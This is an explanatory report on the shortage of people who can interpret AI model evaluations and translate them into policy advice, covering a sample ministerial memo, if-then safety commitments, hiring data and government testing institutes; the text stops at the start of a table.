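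A minister can send a letter tomorrow, but passing a law can take years. According to 80,000 Hours, the October 2022 US chip controls left a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud, and the House of Representatives voted to close it only in January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, so disagreement was not the obstacle, and a vote in one chamber still does not change the law.

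Recommendations burden some organisations more than others, and these differences predict many of the objections. Painter describes a company of about 30 people that might have to stop all its research to meet the security standards under discussion. Many companies ask him whether a test measures marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine. Objections also come from inside government. A trade ministry may fear losing investment, while a security agency may want to use the tested capability for defence. Pozniak and Sania warn that hierarchy and confidentiality can distort an evaluation's findings before they reach decision-makers, so an adviser should know who will see a memo first.

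### A one-page memo

The invented test with the planted software flaw can show how these pieces work together. The government in this example, like Britain's, has an agreement to test the developer's models but no law that lets it delay a release.

> **To the minister: decision needed within one week.** The developer plans to release this model in five weeks. We recommend option 2, a further test that would take about three weeks and use 20 new programs and a comparison group without the model. In 3 of 20 tries, the model used ordinary programming tools to find a security flaw that our testers had hidden in a program. That rate matters because an attacker can check whether an attack worked and try again. We are confident about this one flaw, but we do not know how the model would do on other programs, or whether it finds more than a competent person could without it. The people most likely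 to gain are those with some programming skill who could not find such flaws alone. The developer will object that existing tools already do this, and the comparison group would show whether that is true.

| Option | Lever | Trigger | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | None needed | People without the model find the flaws just as often | Evidence that attackers are using the model |
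| 2. Require a further test | Departments may not buy the model until the test is done; for other customers, the minister can only ask the developer to wait | Already met: one confirmed success and no human comparison | The developer refuses, or brings the release forward |
| 3. Restrict access | A request to limit security work to vetted customers; a binding rule would need a new law | The model finds flaws in at least 5 of the 20 programs, and people without it find clearly fewer | A freely downloadable model does just as well, so that the limit would stop nobody |

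The memo leaves out the first team's 20 failures because they do not affect the choice once the model has succeeded. It puts "3 of 20" beside the sentence that explains why the figure matters, so a reader who remembers only one of them is likely to remember the meaning. The last column lists the news that should lead the minister to reopen the decision. Without it, a ministry could keep a restriction long after attackers had found another tool.

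The recommendation could still be wrong. If the comparison group cannot start in time, the minister will face the same choice a week before release with no better evidence. An adviser would have to check the timing before sending the memo, and recommend a narrower test if necessary.

### Deciding the response in advance

The trigger for option 3 is a small if-then commitment, a promise made before the test that a certain result will bring a certain response. METR helped formulate the idea for AI companies in early 2023. Painter says that by February 2025 up to 20 companies had signed the Seoul AI summit commitments, which obliged each of them to publish a policy of this kind. In a typical policy, if a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the company must make sure that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal the model and strip out the refusals.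 If those protections aren't ready, the company stops developing more capable models until they are.

The arrangement is politically useful because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment. If the sceptics are right, no one ever has to act on it. The arrangement also gives a company's safety staff grounds to ask for money and attention, since their unfinished work could hold up a product. It helps ministers too, because the argument about what to do happens before a particular company has a particular model to sell.

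Someone still has to choose the test that stands for the "if" and the score that triggers it. Suppose a model can find a flaw in 25 per cent of all the programs it might be tested on. If the trigger is finding flaws in 5 out of 20 programs, the model would fall short by chance 41 per cent of the time. Lowering the trigger to 3 would cut this to 9 per cent, but a much weaker model, able to find flaws in only 10 per cent of programs, would then set off the trigger 32 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent. Statisticians can calculate these error rates, but the choice of trigger depends on whether a missed danger or a needless restriction would be worse, which is for the minister to decide.

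Deciding whether the condition has been met also takes judgment. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic did not think so. Painter complains that companies publish results that explore what a model can do, when the policy needs evidence that testers made the tasks harder until the model failed. He also worries that nobody outside the companies reads the results closely enough to notice. Failures are also becoming harder to produce. When METR set AI research tasks meant to take a specialist eight hours, models of the time did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that future triggers may have to use other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company's own staff rely on the model.

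The hardest judgement concerns the escape clause. Early versions let a company exceed its own limit if it thought the risk from others was already intolerable and stopping would make things worse. In return, the company would have to tell the authorities, call for state intervention and be open with the public. Painter thought it quite likely that companies would feel pressure to break their limits because a rival had. The commitment would then no longer settle what happens, and the government would need an adviser who could tell from evaluations whether the rival's model really had the capability.

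### What employers ask for

Transluce's 2026 job advertisement for a *Governance & Policy Fellow* offers $200,000 to $300,000 a year to someone with a "genuinely hybrid background". The fellow would help set standards for independent evaluators, explain the laboratory's research, and support its work with CAISI, the EU AI Office and UK AISI. By contrast, 80,000 Hours describes a career path in this work mainly for people with technical training.

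| Skill | Transluce's advertisement | 80,000 Hours' profile |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Understands how testers evaluate AI and what makes a test rigorous; no mention of programming | Quantitative skills, knowledge of how AI systems work, and programming for most roles |
| Policy experience | Hands-on policy or legal work related to AI, ideally inside government or in legal practice | Useful but not required; political and bureaucratic skills matter as much as technical ones in policy jobs |
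| Communication | Policy briefs, press releases, meetings with officials and public speaking | Explaining technical ideas to staffers, directors and reporters |
| Research | Academic writing and high-quality research | Helpful; a single widely read analysis can establish someone quickly |

80,000 Hours and Transluce both want people who can translate between technical work and policy. 80,000 Hours tells technical readers that they can learn the policy side, while Transluce asks for experience of how institutions work and only fluency on the technical side. They differ partly because a careers guide is meant to widen the pool of candidates and a job advertisement is meant to narrow it.

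Neither list mentions estimating the probability of harm or the cost of a set of options, although the memo needed both. Transluce's list comes closer to covering the policy half, because it asks for someone who has seen how governments make decisions and can "craft policy approaches that have meaningful impact". Few people could have both that experience and technical fluency in their first job, so an employer using Transluce's list is recruiting people who have already had a career.

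## How good is the evidence that such people are scarce?

An employer who wants technical fluency and years of government experience in one person will struggle to hire, but that does not always mean there is a shortage. Many kinds of employers say they cannot find the right staff, and the number who say so can fall when they are asked more carefully. In a 2011 survey sponsored by an American manufacturing trade association, 74 per cent of firms agreed that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly hurt their ability to expand or become more productive. Soon afterwards two researchers, Osterman and Weaver, asked a sample made up mostly of plant managers whether a lack of skilled workers was a major obstacle to financial success, and only 16 per cent agreed. The two questions differed, but manufacturing wages had not risen either, though they normally do when firms compete for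 scarce workers.

Most of the evidence about bridging roles also comes from employers' statements, so it helps to know first what other signs a shortage would produce.

### How economists recognise a shortage

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting gap between the number of workers employers want and the smaller number available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions in a particular place and time. An office that offers half the usual salary and gets no applicants does not meet this definition, because a better offer would solve its problem.

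Barnow and colleagues write that the best sign of a shortage is an increase in the number of vacancies and in how long they last. Pay should also rise faster than in jobs with similar requirements. Employers who cannot find people usually respond, for example by advertising more widely, lowering the minimum qualifications, training recruits or contracting work out. Barnow and colleagues looked for these signs in four American occupations with a reputation for shortages, including pharmacists and special education teachers. They found no shortage in any of the four, perhaps because they did the research during a severe recession.

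Two of their warnings apply to bridging roles. They consider interviews an imprecise way to detect a shortage, and they complain that official job categories are too broad. For example, all computer programmers count as one occupation, even though employers want particular programming languages. Bridging roles have no official category. Vacancies are also an imperfect sign of a shortage, because some are always open even in a healthy job market. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) cautions that employers can have vacancies without a shortage.

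Economists also ask how quickly supply can respond. In 2021, when companies in surveys were naming recruitment as the biggest barrier to their use of AI, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared employment and pay across AI occupations between 2015 and 2019. Both had grown extremely fast for computer research scientists, who need years of advanced study, so demand probably exceeded supply. Demand for software developers and data scientists was high too, but universities were already producing more of them. The researchers found no notable gap for project managers and user interface designers. In a CSET article about the study, the MIT economist David Autor contrasted most AI skills with those of surgeons and nuclear engineers, who take five to ten years to train.

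In *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill, CSET researcher Diana Gehlhaus distinguishes a skills shortage from a local shortage. A skills shortage means too few people have the skill. A local shortage affects one organisation or area, and its causes can include low pay, poor hiring practices, few chances of promotion or unusually specific requirements. Anyone who says bridging roles are hard to fill could be describing either.

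### What employers said between 2023 and 2025

Sam Clarke published the earliest of the main sources in 2023, after interviewing a few people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and consulting two others about technical work. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, still considered Clarke's interviews by far the most comprehensive public account of what AI governance employers want.

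All the employers wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals. Clarke reported that demand was high because chances to pass useful policies had become more frequent, and that few people could do the work because it required an unusual combination of skills. They had to judge whether a policy would do more good than harm overall and work out exactly what people in a ministry or company would have to do to carry it out. That combination did not include reading test results. Model evaluations appeared elsewhere, on a list of technical work that would help governance, alongside information security and forecasting.

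The closest role to a bridging one that Clarke described was for technical researchers who could handle questions nobody had yet stated precisely, such as how good decentralised AI training would become. Clarke considered these people especially undersupplied because they need strategic judgement as well as technical expertise. The interviews therefore give some support to the claim that people with both kinds of skill are scarcer than people with one, though this pair of skills is only similar to the pair needed to interpret evaluations and recommend policy.

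The employers' accounts are limited evidence of a shortage, because they describe people the employers would like to hire rather than posts they had advertised and failed to fill. Clarke warned that an employer's interest in a type of person did not mean that a vacancy was coming. One reader also asked which countries the gaps were in, since someone well qualified to work on British policy may be badly underqualified to work on American policy.

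Reuel and Bucknall, who had helped to define technical AI governance, wrote a 2024 position paper with Soder and Undheim for a machine-learning conference. They argued that regulators were assuming technical methods that did not yet exist, and they called for more technical expertise inside governing institutions.

The position paper's argument is about what governments need, and it can be right even if no employer has trouble hiring. A ministry that has never created a post for someone who understands evaluations has no vacancy to fill. Barnow and colleagues use an older term, "social demand shortage", for a market that produces fewer workers of some kind than society would like. In that case, the remedy starts with governments creating and funding posts, so the paper fits the claim that there are too few jobs at least as well as the claim that there are too few candidates.

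The 80,000 Hours survey asked employers more directly about scarcity. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports answers from 38 leaders of organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. He and Benjamin Todd asked, among other things, which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. The answers that Barnes singles out are:

- the organisation-building skills of a great chief of staff;
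- policy experience;
- fluency in Mandarin;
- European citizenship together with knowledge of AI.

Policy experience, which is on this list, is half of what a bridging role requires, and the European item probably reflects the need for citizens who can work in EU institutions. Nobody asked respondents about the ability to interpret evaluations, so its absence from the list is not evidence either way. Barnes does not give the number of respondents behind each item.

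The survey also gives some reason to doubt that the shortage will last. Respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone entering AI policy. Several said that, except for jobs in technical research, a talented or moderately experienced person could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship. If they are right, new people could qualify for junior posts within a few years. But a bridging role may require more knowledge of AI than they had in mind, since a short course can explain what an evaluation is without teaching people to recognize one that fails to bring out a model's full abilities.

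### What 3,654 job postings show

Before writing her review, Zurek counted the skill tags on 3,654 postings for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board gives each posting one or more tags for the skills the employer asked for. Research was the most common tag, on 43 per cent of postings, followed by policy, on 24 per cent. Research and policy were also the most common pair, appearing together on 414 postings (11.3 per cent), followed by research and software engineering, on 362.

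The 414 postings with both tags are not by themselves evidence of strong demand for people who combine the two skills, because two common tags will often appear on the same posting by chance. If employers' need for research were unrelated to their need for policy, about 383 postings would still have carried both tags. The table gives the same comparison for different kinds of employer.

| Employer | Postings | Tagged both research and policy | Expected if the tags were unrelated |
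|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 414 (11.3%) | 383 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 76 (17.3%) | 61 |
| Universities | 229 | 46 (20%) | 44 |
| UK AISI | 215 | 27 (12.6%) | 46 |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 39 (22.8%) | 52 |

Non-governmental organisations ask for research and policy skills together more often than chance would predict. UK AISI, which would seem to need bridging roles most, asks for the pair much less often. Some of the difference arises because the job board lists only a posting's main skills, which makes every pair rarer. But research and software engineering appeared together on 45 of the institute's postings, slightly more than the 39 that chance would give. The institute seems to recruit researchers and policy staff mostly for separate jobs. It may then rely on the two groups to interpret results together, a sensible arrangement that reduces the number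 of people who must do both.

The tags cannot show whether any of these jobs required someone to read evaluations, because "research" covers legal and policy research as well as experiments. Of the 44 postings with a legal tag, 19 also had both the research and policy tags, and a lawyer comparing liability rules would fit all three without reading any evaluations. The tags can also miss relevant jobs, since a policy adviser at UK AISI might interpret test results every week in a post tagged only "policy". An accurate count would require reading the full job descriptions, and even those often leave out the day-to-day work.

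Counts of the wider AI workforce have a similar problem. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) warn that counts based on occupations or skills can be too high because they mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and workers whose tasks AI may change.

Even if every job were tagged correctly, the data would describe only employers' demand. They don't include how long each job stayed open, how many people applied, what it paid or whether it was filled. Zurek also notes that many jobs never reach the board, that senior ones are probably the most underrepresented, and that some employers advertise the same job twice. The postings therefore show that employers want research and policy skills, sometimes together, but they aren't enough to establish a shortage in any of the three senses.

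### What the 2026 review found, and where it stopped

In late April 2026 Zurek collected every public post and document she could find from roughly the previous three years about hiring and training in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI. She wrote that some newer data pointed to a high need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Of the five sources, hers gives the most direct support for the claim that people who can bridge technical and policy work are scarce. It is also the hardest to check, because the data are unpublished and readers can't tell how many employers gave this answer or what kind of technical understanding they meant.

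Zurek describes public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations as "close to zero" and says she is less certain about this part of the field than about any other. She lists eight skills that governance jobs may require, including social skills, a sense of political timing, and a combined technical and policy background, which includes familiarity with evaluations. She also points out that employers often need someone who can live in Washington or Brussels, has the right citizenship, can obtain a security clearance or has a particular degree. Each condition shrinks the pool of candidates and can make a post hard to fill even when plenty of people have the skills, which Gehlhaus would call a local shortage.

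The review's request for experienced political operators supports the claim that senior people are scarce. Zurek finds the same pattern in technical research, where many programmes train junior researchers but few people are available to supervise them. She bases this partly on a post by John Teichman of MATS, a large research fellowship, who had interviewed hiring managers in the field. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) gives a rough measure of how far hiring favours senior people. On 17 June 2026 it recorded 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations whose hiring systems its compiler could read automatically. Of these jobs, 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title and 6 per cent, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The sample is tiny, covering eight organisations on a single day, and it does not separate governance jobs from technical ones. A lack of advertised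 junior posts also fits the claim that there are too few jobs, since an employer with little money may spend it on one experienced person.

### Many applicants, few places, and places left empty

Many people apply for research fellowships, which suggests that capable people are not simply lacking. These fellowships offer weeks or months of supervised project work, and they reject almost all applicants. Zurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

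Rates like these exaggerate how hard it is for any one person to get in. The MATS rate for 2025 rises to about 7 per cent among applicants who completed every stage. People also apply to several programmes at once. Someone with a 3 per cent chance at each of five would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one offer, if the decisions were independent. Low rates also do not show how many applicants were qualified, though they do show that many people are interested in the field.

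Fellowships train far more people in technical research than in governance and policy. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Her best guess for governance and policy programmes, of which she identified 15 to 20, is in the "mid-hundreds". *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, has a similar imbalance, with over 200 profiles from MATS and 11 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it is a poor guide to the exact ratio. The imbalance makes it plausible that policy knowledge is scarcer than technical knowledge, as the 80,000 Hours respondents also suggested. Neither set of numbers covers people who learned the job in a ministry, a law firm or a university.

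Even the smaller stream of people looks large compared with the number of advertised jobs. The 414 postings tagged with research and policy average about 138 a year, of which about 22 are from public institutions. If around 500 people finish governance programmes each year, there are more than three for every research and policy posting. The comparison is crude, because one posting may lead to several hires, the job board misses many government jobs, and some fellows already have work or return to their studies. Still, it fits a shortage of jobs better than a shortage of junior candidates.

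Some programmes with more than enough applicants still leave places empty, which is the hardest fact to fit into either account. Zurek reports that many technical fellowships, and at least a few in governance, admit fewer people than they could. She suggests that the governance programmes may not be finding enough applicants who meet the basic requirements, which would support the claim that qualified people are scarce. By contrast, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, describes "near misses", people who would have been a good fit but whom the programme had no room to take.

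Programmes may also leave places empty because they select poorly. Zurek notes that large fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort, so staff can spend very little time on each, and that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. A programme may therefore reject people who would have done well and conclude that few good people applied. Nobody has published a comparison of how rejected and accepted applicants later performed, so the size of this error is unknown.

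Employers behave in a similar way. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field stayed open for months. Some interviewees said employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

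Most of the professionals came to the interviewers after reading an earlier article about the field's hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents people whom the process had frustrated. Some employers had good reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Still, an employer who rejects 20 plausible people and waits for a better one is partly choosing to leave the job vacant. Several interviewees also described job advertisements that combined unrelated functions, which can create the unusually specific requirements that Gehlhaus lists among the causes of local shortages.

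### How independent the sources are

Three of the five main sources are closely connected. Barnes ran the employer survey and supplied the job-board data that Zurek analysed, and Zurek's review draws on both the survey and the analysis. Zurek took up the subject during the Astra Fellowship, a training programme in the same field, and had been in AI safety for four months when she published the review. She warns that much of her information came from a few organisations, and that one of the main ones was MATS, which trains researchers.

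80,000 Hours runs the job board, and its newsletter about the survey encouraged readers to apply for more than 300 jobs. Organisations like these know the market well and have honest reasons to believe that the field needs more people, but they also attract funding, applicants and attention when others believe it. This incentive is a reason for more caution about the general claim that talent is scarce than about details that weaken it, such as Barnes's report that one to three years of policy experience is plenty.

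The labour-market research from Georgetown has no such stake in bridging roles, but it covers broad occupations and uses pay and employment data that end in 2019. It showed that the popular belief that AI talent is scarce could be mostly wrong and still hold for one specialised group. It did not examine whether people who turn evaluations into policy advice are such a group.

### The economic test applied to bridging roles

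The table sets the economists' signs of a shortage against the evidence for bridging roles.

| Sign | What is known | How well it fits a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies stay open for unusually long | Posts in AI safety often stay open for months, but no figures cover bridging roles alone | Partly, since some employers choose to wait |
| Pay rises faster than in similar jobs | Transluce offered $200,000 to $300,000 in 2026; there is no published series to compare it with | Unknown |
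| Employers lower their requirements or train people | Fellowships have multiplied, but many employers still look for experience and several skills at once | Mixed |
| Supply takes years to respond | Barnes's respondents think one to three years of policy experience is enough; senior people take much longer | Poorly for junior posts, well for senior ones |

Of the missing evidence, pay figures matter most. Transluce's offer is high for a policy job, which might mean that employers are competing for scarce people. It might equally reflect what AI companies pay for technical fluency of any kind, in which case a think tank that cannot match it has a budget problem. Two or three years of advertised salaries for comparable posts would help show which explanation is right. Government salaries would be a poor substitute, because officials set them by rule, so they can stay flat during a severe shortage.

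Employers' refusal to lower their requirements is also ambiguous evidence. Barnow and colleagues would expect employers who face a real shortage to accept less experienced people and train them, but AI safety employers often don't. That weakens the case for a shortage of people who could learn the job, though it is consistent with a shortage of people who can already do it unsupervised and could check a newcomer's work.

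The claim that senior people are scarce has the best support of the three, although that evidence covers AI safety as a whole. A scarcity of junior jobs is plausible, given the ratio of fellows to postings. The claim that people with both skills are rarer than people with either one rests mainly on a few employers' opinions from 2023 and unpublished data from 2026. It may well be true, because a job that needs two uncommon skills will usually have fewer candidates than a job that needs one. But that reasoning applies to any pair of skills, and it does not show that employers need more of these people than they can find.

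## Why do so few people learn both halves of the job?

Few people work on AI safety at all, so few have the chance to learn both halves of the job. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The most detailed public count, an organisation-by-organisation tally from September 2025, found about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022.

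These totals are rough because the person who made them judged from websites how many of each organisation's staff should be counted. A researcher at one academic centre said its figure was far too low, while someone at another thought only about a quarter of its 25 people should count. A grantmaker in the field has since said that even 1,400 is probably too low, because the count missed many company staff and university researchers. The companies' own safety teams may not be large either. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

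The count also lists technical and non-technical organisations separately. It puts about 100 people at the three organisations listed as evaluators, with 50 at UK AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. UK AISI is also on the non-technical list, with 25 people in governance. Neither list has a category for people who do both kinds of work, so the count doesn't show how many there are.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

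In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, funding bodies and government. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, so the findings on governance come from only a few. Teichman also reports impressions rather than counts.

His main finding, on which Zurek drew, is that there are too few senior people to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers well, even if there is money to hire more. Managers therefore look for recruits who can set their own direction and contribute at once. They also need to avoid hiring mistakes, so they rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. A few large organisations did have room for more staff, but internal headcount rules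 stopped them from hiring.

Fellowships worsen the ratio of newcomers to people already in the field. Zurek's forecast for 2026 implies at least three new technical research fellows for every person counted in technical work in 2025. Even if that count missed half the field, the new fellows would outnumber everyone already there, including juniors.

The problem is probably more severe for bridging roles, since a newcomer needs correction on both evaluation and policy. An evaluator can explain why a test understates a model's ability, and an experienced official can explain why a memo will stall in another department, but a newcomer with only one of these supervisors learns half the job.

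AI is also changing what juniors do. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get far more from AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. People often learn to distrust a test by running bad ones, so fewer junior jobs could mean fewer people who interpret results well.

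The same interviewees expected more demand for people who manage projects and turn technical work into action, especially in governance. Nobody knows how reliable such forecasts are. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked its 2024 predictions, though it thought they had been right in direction. Its finding about supervisors deserves more trust, because an organisation that trains junior researchers gains nothing by reporting that the field can't absorb them.

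### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In the governance interviews, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make a regulation. A book can teach those things, but it is much worse at teaching when to raise an issue, how to work with people who disagree, and when to accept part of what one asked for. The interviewees thought people learn these skills by doing the work beside others, and they preferred placing people in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks to having them write policy projects alone.

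Even policy specialists have to learn on the job. On a Lawfare podcast, a former White House AI adviser described his knowledge of the federal government as intermediate, because he had mostly researched state and local policy before. He encountered many new concepts during his four months at the White House.

Much of the work of advising policymakers is also hidden from people who want to learn it. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 post by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), reports that 70 per cent of the centre's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. He had moved from technical research two years earlier and at first found this kind of work alien and slightly distasteful. A student can learn about evaluations by reading METR's papers and repeating some of the analysis, but can rarely see the memos that changed a minister's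 mind, let alone those that failed.

He says that many technically trained newcomers treat a meeting as their one chance and arrive with urgent talking points, as he once did. In France, where he thinks three or four people in the executive matter for AI policy and all know one another, that approach can end the relationship. He now asks what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it, and waits until the official calls with a question closer to his own concerns. He runs an organisation that works this way, so he has an interest in defending it. One reader objected that private advice escapes criticism, so a poor adviser may never find out why the calls stopped. The same problem affects learners, because people improve slowly without feedback.

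### What each career rewards

A researcher who wants to learn the policy half has to take time from work that counts towards a career. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes this trade-off among researchers who apply AI to social problems. One said that a doctoral student might spend months on engineering to get a system into use, with no clear route to a paper, while peers published three papers a year. Another had presented field work as only an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

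Publishing habits may also discourage researchers from discussing what their findings mean for policy. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026) links the absence of policy implications to publication at conferences, which tend to favour technical novelty and whose reviewers do not require them. The paper covers AI for teaching social and emotional skills, a young field. It also acknowledges that few studies there provide enough evidence to show when a policy would work, so leaving out policy implications is sometimes the honest choice.

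Supervisors can add to the pressure. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers also reported less work across disciplines than the others.

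Survey respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them on a scale from 0 to 4. Career impact scored 0.9 and publication 1.0, well below lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of time at 2.6. But the questions covered experiments and interviews with people, not policy work, and the survey missed researchers whom the incentives had driven out of the field. Lack of time is also not separate from career incentives, since people tend to find time for whatever their employer rewards. Still, the ratings are a reason not to blame everything on the pressure to publish.

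Policy work can even help an academic career. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (Tomokiyo, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2025) matched 101 researchers who had helped to develop the World Health Organization's 2021 air quality guideline with 101 peers who had similar topics, publication counts and citations in 2015, before the work began. The guideline group had clearly more citations from policy documents by 2020 and clearly more academic citations by 2022. Part of the gap may exist because the WHO picked people whose careers were already rising in ways that past citations did not capture.

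But a guideline is a public document that rests on scientific papers, and 55 per cent of the academic papers this one cited were by people who had worked on it. A memo to one official earns no citations. Academics can therefore expect credit for the policy work that most resembles research, and much less for private work like CeSIA's. Policy offices favour memos over technical study. An adviser who spends a month learning how testers draw out a model's best performance writes no memos that month, and colleagues may not notice any difference in the next one.

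Some people also overestimate how much technical research they would give up by moving into policy. UK AISI's departing chief scientist writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take", because independent researchers had far more to do than he had realised. In his first days, he advised on the wording of the Seoul summit commitments. He hopes to recruit his successor, so he has a reason to present the job favourably, but he is also admitting his own mistake.

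### A field that evaluators have barely reached

Foreign policy shows what happens when few people have both kinds of knowledge. Pozniak and Sania built their evidence map from 93,684 records dated between 2018 and 22 April 2026, drawn from three overlapping collections: papers from the main AI conferences and journals, work on AI governance and safety, and research close to diplomacy and security. They searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records for terms related to AI, evaluation and statecraft, used a language model to help sort the 1,370 strongest candidates, and checked the important cases by hand.

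Of the final 12 papers, five tested AI on real foreign-policy questions, such as whether language models escalate a crisis in a war game or show bias about disputed territory. The other seven used strategy games, mainly Diplomacy and Civilization. Another 413 papers covered related subjects such as cyber operations and general negotiation.

The 12 papers are 0.015 per cent of the records, but almost any single policy area would be a tiny share of all AI research, so the absolute number is more informative. It could be somewhat too low, because the screening did not use full texts. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records that their search had rejected and found no missed papers. If those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6 per cent of the roughly 78,000 rejected records could still be relevant, or about 470 papers. The real number of missed papers is surely much smaller, because a paper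 that tests AI on diplomacy will usually mention diplomacy in its abstract. Classified work is a larger gap, which the map cannot cover.

Pozniak and Sania think researchers mostly start with a model and a way it might fail, then choose tasks that expose the failure. Strategy games suit that approach because they have rules, scores and winners, which real negotiations lack. Designing a better test would require knowing what a desk officer does all day, and the people who know this have little reason to publish it. As a result, evaluators can't learn the subject from the literature, and diplomats looking for research on the AI tools arriving in their ministries will find very little.

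### Experienced people who cannot get in

People who already know policy could in principle learn the technical half of the job. The 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 about moving into AI safety included people from government, law and policy. Thirteen, who had worked for an average of 15 years, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt it, and seven came to think that continuing to try was unsustainable.

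Part of the trouble was that employers had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, as three organisations admitted. Nine candidates did not know which signals mattered. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed, and whether they used the right vocabulary. A public-health specialist who had spent most of a 20-year career in government said several people had told her that former officials were too rigid for AI work.

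The interviews covered many kinds of job, including operations and communications, so their findings are not specific to bridging roles. It is also reasonable for employers to want people who know the field. In a separate set of interviews, hiring staff thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, at least for management and operations roles. An experienced organiser in the field doubted this, unless the newcomer had a lot of individual mentoring. If he is right, these professionals face the same shortage of supervisors as the juniors.

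### Which causes could training change?

Some of the difficulty is part of the work, because officials will continue to keep advice private and no course can replace a senior adviser's years of experience.

Learning both halves is easier for a junior post. Barnes's respondents asked for no more than a few years of policy experience, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, most such jobs require knowledge of how AI systems work but not the skills of a leading researcher. A bridging role requires more than that, but preparing for it probably takes much less time than training as a surgeon. The difficulty of the skills doesn't by itself explain why so few people have both.

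Universities and fellowships usually teach the technical half in one place, and people learn the policy half later, somewhere else, if they get in. Small changes to this need not cost much. Raji developed a course on prediction, AI and public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 2025. It was open to policy students and to doctoral students in computer science and statistics. Sharing a classroom does not give anyone experience of government, but it lets each group learn early what the other needs.

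Testing is also easier than government to learn from the outside. Most of what a reader needs to know about testing is in public papers, so officials can begin learning it on their own, but engineers cannot learn how a ministry works from inside a laboratory. Nobody has compared the two routes, but it may therefore be easier to teach officials to read evaluations than to teach evaluators how government works, if an experienced tester corrects the officials' first attempts.

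The little direct evidence available suggests that people learn both halves where testers and officials work side by side. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people about how they interpret evaluation results. Three counted as both technical and policy specialists, and all three worked on evaluation in government agencies. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, so the pattern could be chance, and the agencies may have hired people who already had both skills. But UK AISI's job postings seldom ask for research and policy skills together, which suggests that at least some people learn the second half after they arrive. The institute's chief scientist at first spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on one narrow technical subject, but by the end he was spending 80 per cent of it on broad questions across the institute.

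If people learn both halves by working in such a team, the number of places on these teams matters more than the number of courses. Most of the places are in governments, where pay, citizenship rules and security clearance limit who can take them.

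## Why do governments struggle to hire and keep them?

The few people who can both interpret AI evaluations and turn them into policy recommendations seem to have learned how in teams where testers and officials work together. Three public bodies have the best-known teams of this kind. The EU AI Office has a law to enforce but fills its posts slowly. UK AISI hires technical people quickly, though often for only two years. CAISI has respected testers but a small budget and no permanent head.

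| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
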